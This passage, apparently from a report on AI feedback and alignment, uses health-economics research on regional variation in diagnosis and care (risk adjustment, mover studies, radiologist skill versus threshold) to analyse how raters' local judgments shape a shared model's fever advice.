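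The calculation also needs several communities with malaria. In this example, North supplies a third of the ratings from malarial places. If it supplied all of them, the average for those places would be North's average, and malaria would seem to explain whatever North's raters preferred there.

The result can depend heavily on what the researcher adjusts for. *Risk adjustment methods for Home Care Quality Indicators (HCQIs)* compared home care in Ontario and Winnipeg. Before adjustment, Ontario's rate of falls was 3.6 percentage points higher than Winnipeg's. After adjustment by three different methods, it was 1.7 points higher, 0.7 points higher and 1.4 points lower. Love (2013), in *Variation in medical practice*, criticises researchers who define variation as a difference in standardised rates without settling which factors to standardise for. A developer who reports an adjusted score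 should therefore also list the adjustments.

Love also warns against drawing conclusions about individual clinicians from figures for a whole area. Malaria may explain much of North's average but not justify a particular rater's choices, because that rater might work in a part of the district without malaria.

### When recorded illness depends on the doctors

Case-mix adjustment assumes that the records describe the patients. But a diagnosis gets into the records only if a doctor looks for the condition, finds it and writes it down, and doctors in some regions are much readier to do this than doctors in others.

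Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, measured the effect by following Medicare patients who moved. They sorted 306 American hospital regions into five groups by intensity of care, using average spending on patients in their last six months of life. They then took people aged 65 or over who had moved between 2001 and 2003 and compared their records from the two years before the move with those from the three years after. They excluded people who died during those three years, moved more than once or got much of their care elsewhere, which reduced the number of movers from 255,264 to 51,914.

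People who started in the same group of regions mostly had similar numbers of diagnoses before they moved, wherever they were going, but their records diverged afterwards. Among people from the least intensive regions, diagnoses of serious chronic conditions rose by 100.8% for those who moved somewhere more intensive and by 61.7% for those who moved to another region in the same group. Laboratory tests rose by 74% and 24% respectively. Each step up the five groups added about 5.9% to a person's risk score. By the end, people who had moved to the most intensive regions had scores 19% higher than those who had moved to the least intensive ones.

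The first group probably had not become that much sicker. After adjustment for age, sex and race, death rates one year after the move were the same for people who had moved to more intensive regions and those who had moved to less intensive ones. Song and colleagues could not rule out some difference in health at the time of the move, and the comparison is weakest for people who began in the most intensive regions. Those who stayed within that group of regions already had more diagnoses than those who left it (0.96 per person compared with 0.79). Some of the extra diagnoses were probably correct, since more testing finds more disease. But a correct diagnosis still biases the comparison if doctors elsewhere would have missed the condition.

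This bias can hide overuse. A region that tests heavily records more illness, so it is expected to provide more care, and its heavy use looks more reasonable. Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013), in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, used insurance claims for about 5.2 million Medicare patients to estimate how much difference this makes. They compared the fifth of regions where doctors saw dying patients most often with the fifth where doctors saw them least often.

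| Regions with the most visits, compared with the fewest | Adjusted for age, sex and race | Also adjusted for recorded illness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 32% higher | 8% higher |
| Death rate | 2% lower | 22% lower |

Before the adjustment for illness, the regions with the most visits spent much more and had nearly the same death rate. The adjustment made them seem to save many lives at little extra cost, because their patients were recorded as sicker and an ordinary number of deaths therefore looked low. The extra patients diagnosed in such regions may also be less ill than the typical patient diagnosed elsewhere, according to a study quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Are you really sicker?*.

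### Removing the region's effect

Wennberg and colleagues corrected the illness measures by subtracting the part that a region's visit rate could predict. The corrected measures explained 21–24% of the regional variation in death rates, about twice as much as the originals. The correction assumes that visit rates are unrelated to real illness. Visit rates had no correlation with death rates across the 306 regions, which supports this assumption, but regions with more visits could still have more arthritis or other illness that seldom kills.

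Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2014), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, used people who moved to correct the measures in another way. Their model divides a person's recorded illness into parts:

recorded illness = true illness + effect of place + effect of year + chance

If a person's recorded illness jumps when they move to a new region, the model attributes the jump to the place. The study's 2016 online appendix reports that the jump was about half the difference in recorded illness between the old and new regions. About half of the regional variation in recorded illness therefore came from the regions' own practices.

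They then estimated how far patients' health could explain the gap in care between high-use and low-use regions. On average, the regions above the median used about a third more care than those below it. The table gives the share of that gap explained by each of four measures of illness.

| Measure of illness | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare risk score | 44% | 22% |
| Charlson index, a weighted count of conditions | 48% | 24% |
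| Iezzoni count of serious chronic conditions | 48% | 26% |
| Medicare's count of 27 chronic conditions | 79% | 37% |

The corrected range of 22–37% is the same in the 2014 working paper and the 2016 published version. A researcher who trusted the raw count of 27 conditions would conclude that sicker patients explained most of the gap, when they may account for little more than a third of it. Even the corrected figures are predictions and don't prove that illness caused the difference in care. The correction also can't remove the extra diagnoses that some people collect because they see doctors more often wherever they live.

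The online appendix also reports that recorded illness fell after moves to less intensive regions about as sharply as it rose after moves to more intensive ones. This pattern fits better with regional differences in how often doctors record conditions that patients already have than with differences in how much disease they discover, because patients would normally keep a diagnosis after moving away.

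The 2017 article used the same approach to calculate a correction for each region. Miami's average risk score fell by 13%, the largest reduction, and that of St. Paul, Minnesota, rose by 10%, the largest increase. Patients in McAllen, Texas, had looked 25% sicker than patients in El Paso, but 15% sicker after the correction, so they probably were sicker, though by less than the records suggested. The increase for St. Paul matters as much as the reduction for Miami, because a region that records little illness can look wasteful even when its patients need the care.

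This correction would not transfer directly to malaria. It treats a sudden change after a move as a fault in the records, which is reasonable for diabetes, since a new address is unlikely to cause diabetes within a year. But a child who moves to North does face a higher risk of malaria, so the correction would remove the circumstance that justifies North's preference.

### Who describes the community?

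A developer might collect context by asking raters to tag each case, letting communities write their own prompts, or asking each community to describe itself. All of this information would come from the people whose judgment is in question, much as a region's diagnoses come from its own doctors. No one appears to have measured the resulting bias in AI feedback, so what follows is an inference from the medical research.

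Suppose raters tag each child's fever as mild or serious before choosing an answer. Across all districts, they tag 40% of cases as mild. They favour home care for 60% of the mild cases and 10% of the serious ones, which comes to 30% overall. South's raters favour home care in 55% of cases, so the gap is 25 points. But because of the withdrawn guidance, they also regard more fevers as mild, and tag 80% of cases that way. With that mix of tags, we would expect them to favour home care in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%, of cases. Adjusting for the tags therefore shrinks the gap to 5 points and hides most of South's error.

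The difference in tags would reveal the problem if all the districts had tagged the same questions. But if each district wrote its own, South's tags could equally mean that its children had milder fevers.

North could mislead a developer in the opposite direction. A district that tests every feverish child will record more malaria than one that has just as many infected children but tests only the sickest. If the developer adjusted for recorded cases, North's frequent testing would raise its case count and so seem more justified, while a district that seldom tested would seem to have little reason for caution.

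| Source of context | How local judgment can affect it | A more independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of malaria cases | More testing finds more cases | Blood tests from a random sample of children |
| Tags such as "mild" | Raters may apply the standard that is in dispute | The child's age, temperature and days of fever |
| Locally written prompts | Writers leave out what they think unimportant | Prompts with required details, checked by people elsewhere |
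| A community's self-description | Staff may report their own opinion as what families want | A survey of families |

The third column follows the same principle as Song and colleagues, who recommended adjusting for facts that depend less on diagnostic habits, such as the stage of a cancer and patients' own reports of whether they smoke. Wennberg, Sharp and colleagues (2014), in *A population health approach to reducing observational intensity bias*, similarly urged researchers to develop measures of risk that don't depend on recorded diagnoses. Leaving context out would not solve the problem, since the physicians in the HealthBench data disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context.

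Communities may also have a reason to describe themselves in a particular way. Private Medicare insurers earn more when their members look sicker, so they have an incentive to record every possible diagnosis, as *Provider Attribution in Medicare* points out. To measure how intensively private plans recorded illness, *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (2026) followed 128,455 people who switched to them from traditional Medicare. If a tag such as "high malaria risk" made the shared model follow a community's preferences more closely, raters might use it more freely. Independent measurements would be especially useful for any tag that affects the model's advice.

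### When a clinic lacks equipment

Adjusting for accurate context can also hide a problem. Suppose raters in another district, West, score the standard advice at 45. The local clinic has run out of malaria tests, so they would rather keep a child with a mild fever at home than send the family on a long journey there. Given how common malaria is in West, the expected score is 65. If the developer also adjusts for the missing tests, the expected score falls to 48, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.

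There is a good case for the second adjustment. West's raters may be choosing the best option they have, and calling them mistaken would blame them for a shortage they can't control. Differences in equipment and staff can even be sensible responses to local needs. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams found that places with sicker populations tended to provide more care to any given patient, perhaps because they had built more hospitals and hired doctors trained in intensive treatment. They therefore caution against treating every difference due to place as waste. Love describes a "constraints" theory in which social and organisational conditions limit what doctors can do, which makes some variation a normal part of medicine.

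The argument against the adjustment is that the shortage may itself be the problem that needs attention. Wennberg and colleagues asked whether the large difference in hospital use between Boston and New Haven meant that one city's residents were getting less than a fair share of resources. Adjusting for the number of hospital beds could remove much of that difference and so hide the question of fairness. *Patterns and impacts of patient migration for primary knee arthroplasty in China* describes patients' travel to other areas for knee replacements as a sign of unequal resources, and gives priority to improving facilities, equipment and staffing in the areas they leave.

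Both sides can be right about West. The 3-point gap suggests that its raters judge much as other raters would if they had no tests, and the 20-point gap shows how far West is from what raters prefer where tests are available. A developer should report both figures, because West would seem to have no problem if only the first were reported, and its raters could look incompetent if only the second were.

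Keeping a child at home may be the best rule while a clinic has no tests but a bad one once it has them. If the developer trains the shared model on West's preferences without mentioning the test shortage, the model may learn that home care suits places with malaria. It could then give that advice in North, and keep giving it in West after the tests arrive.

The shortage may also be a result of poor judgment. If South's staff believe that most feverish children should stay at home, they will use few tests and may order few. A developer who then accepted the shortage as an excuse would be using one effect of the withdrawn guidance to justify another. It would help to know whether South asked for tests and failed to get them.

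A developer could avoid some of these problems by recording the constraint itself. This is a proposal, and no one appears to have tested it on AI feedback. West's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The clinic has no malaria tests |
| Evidence | The supplier's stock records, and West's unfilled order |
| Period | Since 3 March, with a new check due on 17 March |
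| Preferred advice during the shortage | Keep a child with a mild fever at home, but go to the clinic at once if the child gets worse |
| Preferred advice when tests are available | Go to the clinic for a test the same day |

West's raters would score each case twice, first for the clinic as it is and then as if it had tests. The developer would train the model on both sets of scores, with the state of the clinic in the prompt, and supply a current record of that state whenever a parent in West asked for advice. When the tests arrived, someone would update the record and the advice would change without retraining. The record contains no information about individual patients, so West could share it even if its comparisons had to stay in the district.

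An out-of-date record could keep children away from a clinic that has tests again or send families to one that has run out. The record therefore needs a date for a new check. After that date, the assistant should tell parents to call the clinic before they travel.

Scoring each case twice also lets the developer check West's explanation. If West's raters still preferred home care when told to assume that tests were available, the shortage could not be the whole reason. The raters might misjudge what they would do with a full supply, so the developer should compare their predictions with the scores they give after the tests arrive.

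## Comparing communities on the same cases and following people who move

Adjustment relies on records that may reflect the same local habits as the ratings, but a developer can avoid much of this problem by choosing the cases. In a same-case comparison, raters in every community judge the same cases, so differences between cases cannot explain differences in judgment. Another method, the mover design, follows people from one community to another to see which habits they keep.

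### Heart patients on paper

Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, asked whether regional differences in Medicare spending came from doctors or patients. In a postal survey, 598 cardiologists and 967 primary-care doctors said how they would treat patients described in writing. In a separate survey, 2,882 Medicare patients described the care they would want.

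One written case described a 75-year-old with severe heart failure who had symptoms even at rest, despite taking all the medicines likely to help. Up to half of such patients die within a year. American guidelines called for a conversation about palliative care, which aims at comfort, and advised against implanting a defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm. Even so, 62% of the cardiologists would recommend a defibrillator always or most of the time, while only 29% would discuss palliative care that often.

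Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines, and "comforters" if they usually discussed palliative care. About a quarter of the doctors were cowboys, 37% were comforters, and a few were both. In another case, doctors said how soon they would want to see a stable patient again. Doctors who gave similar answers were concentrated in certain regions more than chance would explain.

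They then compared the answers with actual spending on patients in their last two years of life, in the 74 regions with enough responses.

| Answers used to predict spending | Share of regional variation explained |
|---|---|
| Proportions of cowboys and comforters | 36% |
| The same, plus how soon doctors would see a stable patient again | 62% |
| Patients' preferences only | 20% |
| All of the doctors' and patients' answers | 66% |

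Once the calculation included the doctors' answers, the patients' preferences added only 4 points. The relationship is strikingly strong given that the average region had answers from just 13 doctors, since such small samples would normally weaken it.

Cutler and colleagues estimated the doctors' influence by calculating what Medicare would spend if these regions had no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter, and all of them followed the guidelines on repeat visits. End-of-life spending would be 35% lower and total Medicare spending up to 12% lower. They attribute these reductions to removing beliefs that clinical evidence does not support, but they describe the calculation as conjectural. It assumes that changing doctors' beliefs would change spending by as much as the differences between regions suggest.

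"Beliefs" here is again a label for what the other measured factors don't explain. The survey also asked about payment, type of practice and pressure from colleagues, but these explained at most 16% of the differences between individual doctors, and Cutler and colleagues interpret the rest as beliefs. They have a better reason than most to call this remainder unjustified, because the guidelines gave an independent standard for each case. They also found no sign that heart attack patients survived longer in regions with more cowboys. We might expect longer survival there if cowboys intervened more because they were more skilled.

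### Whether written answers match practice

Doctors' survey answers may not match what they do at work. Cutler and colleagues reply that in earlier research, doctors' answers about testing predicted how often patients in their area had coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. In their own study, the answers also predicted regional spending. If the cardiologists had simply been giving the textbook answer, most of them would not have chosen a defibrillator. But the researchers were not allowed to link doctors' answers to the care of their own patients, so the evidence is stronger for regions than for individual doctors.

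This objection matters less for AI feedback in one respect, because the developer trains the model on the ratings themselves. It still matters if the ratings are supposed to show what a good nurse would tell a parent.

Another objection, which the researcher Louise Sheiner raised in 2014, is that doctors who mostly see very sick patients may recommend more care for everyone, including a patient described in writing. Cutler and colleagues found no sign of this. Doctors in the poorest quarter of regions were, if anything, less likely than average to ask for an early repeat visit. The defibrillator was also a poor choice for the patient described, however ill the doctor's other patients were. The risk is greater when a case leaves out context, so each fever case should include where the child lives and which tests the clinic has.

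### Cases with and without a right answer

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) instead used cases with no single right answer. A language model drafted dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, and doctors reviewed 110 of them and kept 50. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a patient against their will in a psychiatric emergency. Twenty-five American doctors each answered every case once, and twelve language models each answered every case ten times.

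The doctors were often divided, with neither option winning more than 70% of their votes in 24 of the 50 cases. But in 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. Each model's answers were rather like those of a single doctor with firm opinions, even in cases that divided the doctors.

Chandak and colleagues estimated the priorities behind these choices with a formula much like the one for reward models:

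log( P / (1 − P) ) = w_A d_A + w_B d_B + w_N d_N + w_J d_J

P is the probability of choosing the first option. Each d measures how much better the first option serves one of four values than the second does, on a scale from −2 to 2. The values are respect for the patient's wishes (A), benefit to the patient (B), avoiding harm (N) and fairness (J). Each w is the weight the doctor or model seems to give the corresponding value.

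The doctors as a group gave 43.7% of the weight to patients' wishes. Eight of the twelve models had priorities within the range found among individual doctors, while the other four gave patients' wishes only 6.1% to 12.8%. These percentages depend on how the researchers labelled the options. When other doctors relabelled them, only six models kept the same top value, although their ranking by how closely they matched the doctors changed little. The doctors were volunteers, mostly recruited through academic hospitals, so they may not represent American doctors in general.

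The formula attributes every choice to values, so errors can be misread as values. A doctor who wrongly believed a treatment was safe would seem to care less about avoiding harm.

A developer could learn more by using both kinds of case. In some fever cases, current guidance would accept either home care or a clinic visit, and in others it would require a visit. The percentages below are invented.

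| District | Choose home care where guidance accepts either | Choose home care where guidance requires a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary districts | 30% | 5% |
| East | 70% | 5% |
| South | 70% | 45% |

East and South look identical in the first set of cases but differ in the second. The medical standard comes from the guidance, not from their ratings, so if the guidance is wrong, the result may be wrong too. The table shows only that the preference of East's raters stays within accepted medical limits, not that they are reporting what families want.

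The developer could also give the shared model these cases before and after tuning. If it starts choosing home care for children who need a clinic, it has probably picked up South's error.

### Answers that are too similar

Comparing communities on the same cases reveals little if the answers they choose from are nearly identical. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, people's choices will not reveal this difference.

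Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among replies to everyday prompts. The replies differed along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models each wrote four replies to a prompt in the usual way, the set included a reply reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time and one emphasizing security only 30% of the time, on average. Asking a model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

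The variety of replies affected what models could learn. Zhang and colleagues had an automated judge pick whichever reply best fitted a chosen value, then trained models on its picks. With ordinary sets of replies, fine-tuning barely moved the models towards that value. When the sets were more varied, the judge preferred the tuned model's replies to the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time. No people made choices in this test, but it shows that training can miss a preference if raters can't express it by choosing between the answers they see.

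Zhang and colleagues used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and 44% of the comparisons include a written reason. Ten raters can show that a prompt divides people, but they are too few to show that countries differ on it, since an equal split between two countries would leave only five raters in each. To compare countries, a developer would need to combine many prompts of the same kind.

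The survey also found that the two dimensions varied little between countries on these prompts but a great deal within each country, which is a reason to be careful about treating countries as communities. The same may not be true of medical questions, because diseases and guidelines differ between countries.

Asking a model for fever advice that reflects diverse values might still not be enough, because the replies could range from very cautious to very relaxed without including the withdrawn guidance. To find out whether South's raters would choose that guidance over the current advice, someone has to include it as an option.

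### What patients take with them

A same-case comparison can show that judgment differs between South and its neighbours, but not why an individual nurse follows the old guidance. She may believe it, or follow it because the clinic expects her to. If she moved to another district, her ratings there would help separate these explanations.

Finkelstein and colleagues, who used movers to correct records of illness, also used them to study how much care patients receive. They followed about half a million Medicare patients who moved between American hospital regions from 1998 to 2008, and compared them with people who stayed. Their model divides the care a person uses into parts:

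y_ijt = α_i + γ_j + τ_t + x_it β + ε_ijt

Here y_ijt is the logarithm of the care that person i uses in region j in year t. The person term α_i stays the same when the person moves, and includes lasting differences in health and preferences. The place term γ_j covers the region's doctors, hospitals and ways of working. The remaining terms stand for the year, the person's age and time since moving, and chance.

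The person and place terms can be separated only if some people move. Suppose a patient moves from Miami, where people use a lot of health care, to Minneapolis, where they use much less. The patient's use should fall to the Minneapolis level if place explains the whole gap, and stay at the Miami level if differences between patients explain it.

The method allows movers to differ from other people and moving itself to affect how much care they need. But it assumes that nothing else changes at the time of the move in a way that depends on where people are going. If people who suddenly fell ill tended to move to high-use regions, the model would wrongly attribute their extra care to those regions. Finkelstein and colleagues could not rule this out, but a sudden illness should cause a temporary rise in care, and they found no such pattern. Their figures show a small upward trend before the move,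 and the results changed only modestly when they used only the years on either side of it.

When people moved, their use of care changed by about half the difference between the two regions. It changed quickly, then stayed at its new level for up to nine years. In the main comparison, between regions above and below the median, 47% of the gap was due to patients. Finkelstein and colleagues summarise their results as 40–50% due to patients and the rest due to place. The patients' share was only 9% for diagnostic tests, which doctors largely control, but 71% for emergency room visits, which patients often decide on themselves.

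### Why two studies disagree about patients

In this study, nearly half of the variation followed the patient, but patients' preferences hardly mattered in the survey by Cutler and colleagues. These results are more compatible than they seem.

The person term includes health as well as preferences. After Finkelstein and colleagues corrected for local differences in diagnosis, health could explain roughly half of the patients' share. That leaves about a quarter of the total variation for preferences and any illness their measures missed. Cutler and colleagues looked mainly at spending on people who were dying, so differences in health could explain less of the variation.

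The studies also covered different kinds of care, and doctors may have more influence over treatment near death than over routine care. When Cutler and colleagues analysed total Medicare spending instead, patients' preference for comfort-oriented care became a statistically significant predictor.

The results also depend on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000, so people who use little care get more weight. When Finkelstein and colleagues repeated their analysis without logarithms, the patients' share fell to 23%. Cutler and colleagues used each region's average spending, which depends heavily on the most expensive patients.

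Cutler and colleagues measured preferences with five questions and about 20 patients per region. They accept that this may understate how much preferences matter, although they found no strong link with spending even in regions with at least 20 responses. The mover design captures any lasting preference, including those the survey didn't ask about. The survey is therefore weak evidence that preferences matter little in medicine generally. A small survey of families in East could similarly understate the families' influence on raters.

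Consistent with the other studies' findings on doctors, Finkelstein and colleagues found larger place effects in regions where more doctors had said in the survey that they favoured aggressive care.

### Doctors who move, and a Swedish comparison

A rater has more in common with a doctor than with a patient, so the closest parallel is a study of doctors who moved. According to Cutler and colleagues, Molitor found in 2018 that cardiologists who moved to regions where treatment was more or less aggressive changed their practice to fit in better with their new colleagues. So professional judgment can change with its surroundings, even after years of training. The finding does not show whether the new habits were better.

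The influence of place can also be small. Johansson and Svensson (2022), in *Regional variation in prescription drug spending*, studied prescription drug purchases by about 930,000 people in Sweden. Average spending in the 21 regions ranged from 7% below the national average to 28% above it. Place explained about 5% of the variation between regions, though this estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval −11% to 21%). It explained about 10% of the variation between the country's 290 municipalities (confidence interval 4% to 16%).

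Johansson and Svensson compare this with mover studies that found place effects of about 50% for Norwegian hospital care, 28% for Dutch prescription drugs and 10–20% for German outpatient care. They think Swedish rules leave little room for local influence. Swedish doctors have little or no financial reason to prescribe more, drug prices are the same nationwide, and pharmacies must offer the cheapest generic version. The studies covered different kinds of care as well as different countries, so the rules may not explain the whole contrast. Similarly, a place effect that a developer measures in one clinic network, or on one kind of question, may not apply to another.

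### Raters who move

Suppose raters in one community approve a type of answer 70% of the time, and raters in another approve it 40% of the time. Raters who move from the first to the second approve it 70% of the time before the move and 55% afterwards. Then

share due to place = (70 − 55) / (70 − 40) = 0.5

Place accounts for half of the gap, and the views raters brought with them account for the rest. The calculation needs ratings from before the move, because people who leave may already be unusual for their community. If these raters had approved the answer only 60% of the time before they left, place would account for a sixth of the gap.

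Moving itself might also make people less approving, say by 3 points. Approval would then fall by 18 points, from 70% to 52%, among raters who move from the first community to the second, and rise by only 12, from 40% to 52%, among those who move the other way. The average size of the two changes is 15 points, the true effect of place. A developer therefore needs raters who move in each direction, as well as raters who stay, to measure any change over time.

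Ideally, movers would rate the same cases before and after they move. Otherwise their ratings might change only because they were seeing different children. The developer would also need dates, an identifier that stays the same for each rater, and some idea of why people moved. A nurse who has stopped believing the old guidance might leave South for that reason, and the calculation would then attribute her change of mind to her new district even though it happened before she moved.

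This method doesn't need a huge number of movers. Suppose each mover rates 50 answers before the move and 50 after, and the true effect of moving varies between raters with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the share due to place would run from about 30% to 70% with 35 movers, and from about 40% to 60% with 140. The intervals would be much wider if the two communities differed by only a few points.

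It is unclear whether anyone has suitable data. Community Alignment contains many ratings per person, with a median of 26 conversations, but Zhang and colleagues did not design it to follow people between communities. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the doctors answered each case only once. Companies that employ raters may have records of people who changed country or employer, but communities that keep their feedback private would have to agree on a way to link a person's ratings.

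If raters work remotely, a developer could randomly assign some of them to another community's team for a few months. Random assignment would remove the problem of people choosing when and where to move. The experiment would measure the influence of colleagues and local instructions, but not of living with malaria. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI feedback.

### Source and justification

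Johansson and Svensson describe regional variation as justified if it comes from differences in health needs, and as a sign of inefficiency if it comes mainly from local supply. Finkelstein and colleagues are more cautious. They warn against treating every place effect as waste, and they point out that a difference that follows patients may come from misinformation. So a difference can be a local norm or a local error whether it stays with the place or follows the people who move.

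| Source | Justified example | Unjustified example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A rater who leaves East still respects a family's wish for home care where it is safe | A nurse who leaves South still follows the withdrawn guidance |
| Place | A rater who moves to North starts to favour same-day blood tests because of malaria | A nurse who moves to South adopts the withdrawn guidance because the clinic expects it |

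Once a developer has other grounds for calling a difference an error, knowing its source still helps in deciding how to fix it. If nurses keep following the withdrawn guidance after they leave South, the remedy is to retrain them, including those who now rate answers for other districts. If they drop it as soon as they leave, the problem is more likely the clinic's written instructions or senior staff, and new raters hired in South would soon make the same mistake.

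## Separating values from skill when outcomes are known

A developer who knows whether a habit belongs to a nurse or to her clinic still doesn't know whether it is good. Knowing what later happened to the children can help. If South's raters recommend home care for children who turn out to need a hospital, they may be bad at recognising those children, or they may see the risk and think it worth taking. Health economists have a method for distinguishing these explanations.

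### Skill and threshold

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, divide an expert's decision into two steps. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray first judges how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, then decides whether that is likely enough to justify a diagnosis and antibiotics. Skill is the accuracy of the first judgment. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be in the second step, and it depends on how the radiologist weighs a missed case against a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as β false alarms, the radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever

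chance of pneumonia > 1 / (1 + β)

A radiologist who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose pneumonia in any patient whose chance of having it is above 20%.

Two rates summarise the results:

true positive rate = cases caught / all patients with pneumonia

false positive rate = false alarms / all patients without pneumonia

A radiologist who diagnoses nobody has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero, and one who diagnoses everybody has 100% for both. Gradually lowering the threshold for diagnosis traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve between these two points. For someone who guesses at random, the curve is a diagonal line, because both rates rise equally. A skilled reader's curve bows above the diagonal, because most of the first patients diagnosed are ill.

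A radiologist's skill determines which curve they are on, and their threshold determines where they are on it. If two radiologists are equally skilled, the one with the lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. A radiologist who catches fewer cases and raises more false alarms than a colleague must be on a lower curve.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

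Chan and colleagues studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Their main analysis covers 3,199 radiologists. They counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia and received one within the next ten days. They could not count false alarms directly, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient who has taken antibiotics had pneumonia.

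Near-random assignment makes up for much of this missing information. The radiologist on call usually reads the next X-ray, so radiologists who work at the same place and time should see about the same proportion of patients with pneumonia. If S is that proportion, P is a radiologist's diagnosis rate and M is the miss rate, then

cases caught = S − M

false alarms = P − (S − M)

with everything measured as a share of the radiologist's patients. If assignment were not random, a radiologist who received sicker patients could diagnose more and miss more without being any less skilled, as Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* points out. Chan and colleagues therefore checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray requests. These strongly predicted which patients received a diagnosis, but hardly predicted whether their radiologist was someone who diagnosed often. There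 were still small imbalances, so the researchers repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 locations, where patients' ages showed no sign of uneven assignment.

Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise their chance of a missed diagnosis from 0.2% to 1.8%. These figures exclude the third of X-rays that doctors probably ordered for another reason, such as a broken rib, and adjust for pneumonia that developed after the X-ray.

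Across radiologists, the miss rate rose by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra percentage point in the diagnosis rate, both overall and in the 44 locations. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, each extra point would have lowered the miss rate by between zero and one point, because one extra diagnosis can prevent at most one miss. The radiologists must therefore have differed in skill. A researcher who assumed equal skill would have to conclude from the same data that treating patients for pneumonia makes them more likely to return with it.

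To measure how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues also had to assume that the severity of illness and the strength of the evidence each follow a bell curve, and that radiologists know how skilled they are. The correlation between a radiologist's evidence and the patient's true condition averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range of 5.60 to 7.91.

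| If all radiologists had | Fall in variation in diagnosis rates | Fall in variation in miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| The same skill | 39% | 78% |
| The same preferences | 29% | No significant change |

The figures in a column need not add up to 100%, because each comes from removing one source of variation while leaving the other in place. They are less certain than the finding that skill differs, because that finding does not depend on the bell curves.

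### Why a less accurate reader may diagnose more

At a ratio of 6.71, a radiologist should diagnose any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 13%. But the same 13% corresponds to different evidence for different readers. An expert may be able to dismiss a faint shadow on an X-ray, while a less accurate reader cannot be sure enough that it is harmless. In the model, the best threshold is

τ = [ v − √(1 − α²) Φ⁻¹( β / (1 + β) ) ] / α

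Here τ is how strong the evidence must be, α is the radiologist's skill, and v is how severe the illness must be to count as pneumonia. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve.

The table shows results for 1,000 patients, 51 of whom have pneumonia, calculated with this formula and the study's estimates. In the total, each miss counts as much as 6.71 false alarms.

| Reader | Diagnosed | Missed | False alarms | Total cost |
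|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of 0.93, own best threshold | 95 | 5.3 | 49 | 85 |
| Skill of 0.76, own best threshold | 118 | 15.4 | 82 | 185 |
| Skill of 0.76, using the other reader's threshold | 95 | 18.7 | 62 | 188 |

The two readers have identical values, yet the less accurate one diagnoses more patients and misses more cases. Requiring that reader to use the expert's threshold prevents about 20 false alarms but adds 3.3 misses, which count as much as 22 false alarms. The rule therefore does slightly more harm than good, and it leaves the far larger difference in skill unchanged.

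Chan and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they simulated policies for all the radiologists. Even the best single threshold made results worse overall. Adjusting each threshold to the radiologist's skill helped a little, but improving skill helped much more. Pairing radiologists at random and combining their judgments could close at most about 35% of the gap between current results and perfect ones, because the estimate assumes that partners make independent mistakes.

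The best number of diagnoses does not always rise as skill falls. A reader who could learn nothing from an X-ray would do best to diagnose nobody, because missing all 51 cases would be as bad as 342 false alarms, while diagnosing everybody would cause 949 false alarms.

### Three communities and a thousand fevers

In an invented example of the method applied to AI feedback, raters in three communities judge the same 1,000 records of children with a fever. Of these children, 100 turned out to need urgent care. Raters flag a case by preferring the answer that sends the child to the clinic that day.

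| Community | Flagged | Urgent cases caught | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 90% | 12% |
| B | 200 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 60% | 16% |
| C | 300 | 97 | 3 | 203 | 97% | 23% |

A and B send the same number of children to the clinic, but B misses 30 more urgent cases and raises 30 more false alarms. No weighting of the two kinds of mistake would make B's choices better than A's, which suggests that they differ in skill.

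C has 93 more false alarms than A and 7 fewer misses, or about 13 extra false alarms for each miss it avoids. People who think a missed case is worse than 13 unnecessary trips to the clinic should prefer C's choices, and everyone else should prefer A's. This may be a difference in values, but C's raters could also be less accurate than A's and flag more cases to compensate.

B also appears to be less skilled than C. Only 30% of the cases B flags are urgent, and if B's raters flag the most worrying cases first, an even smaller share of the next cases should be urgent. Flagging 100 more would therefore catch at most 30 more urgent cases, for a total of 90, while C catches 97 with the same number of flags.

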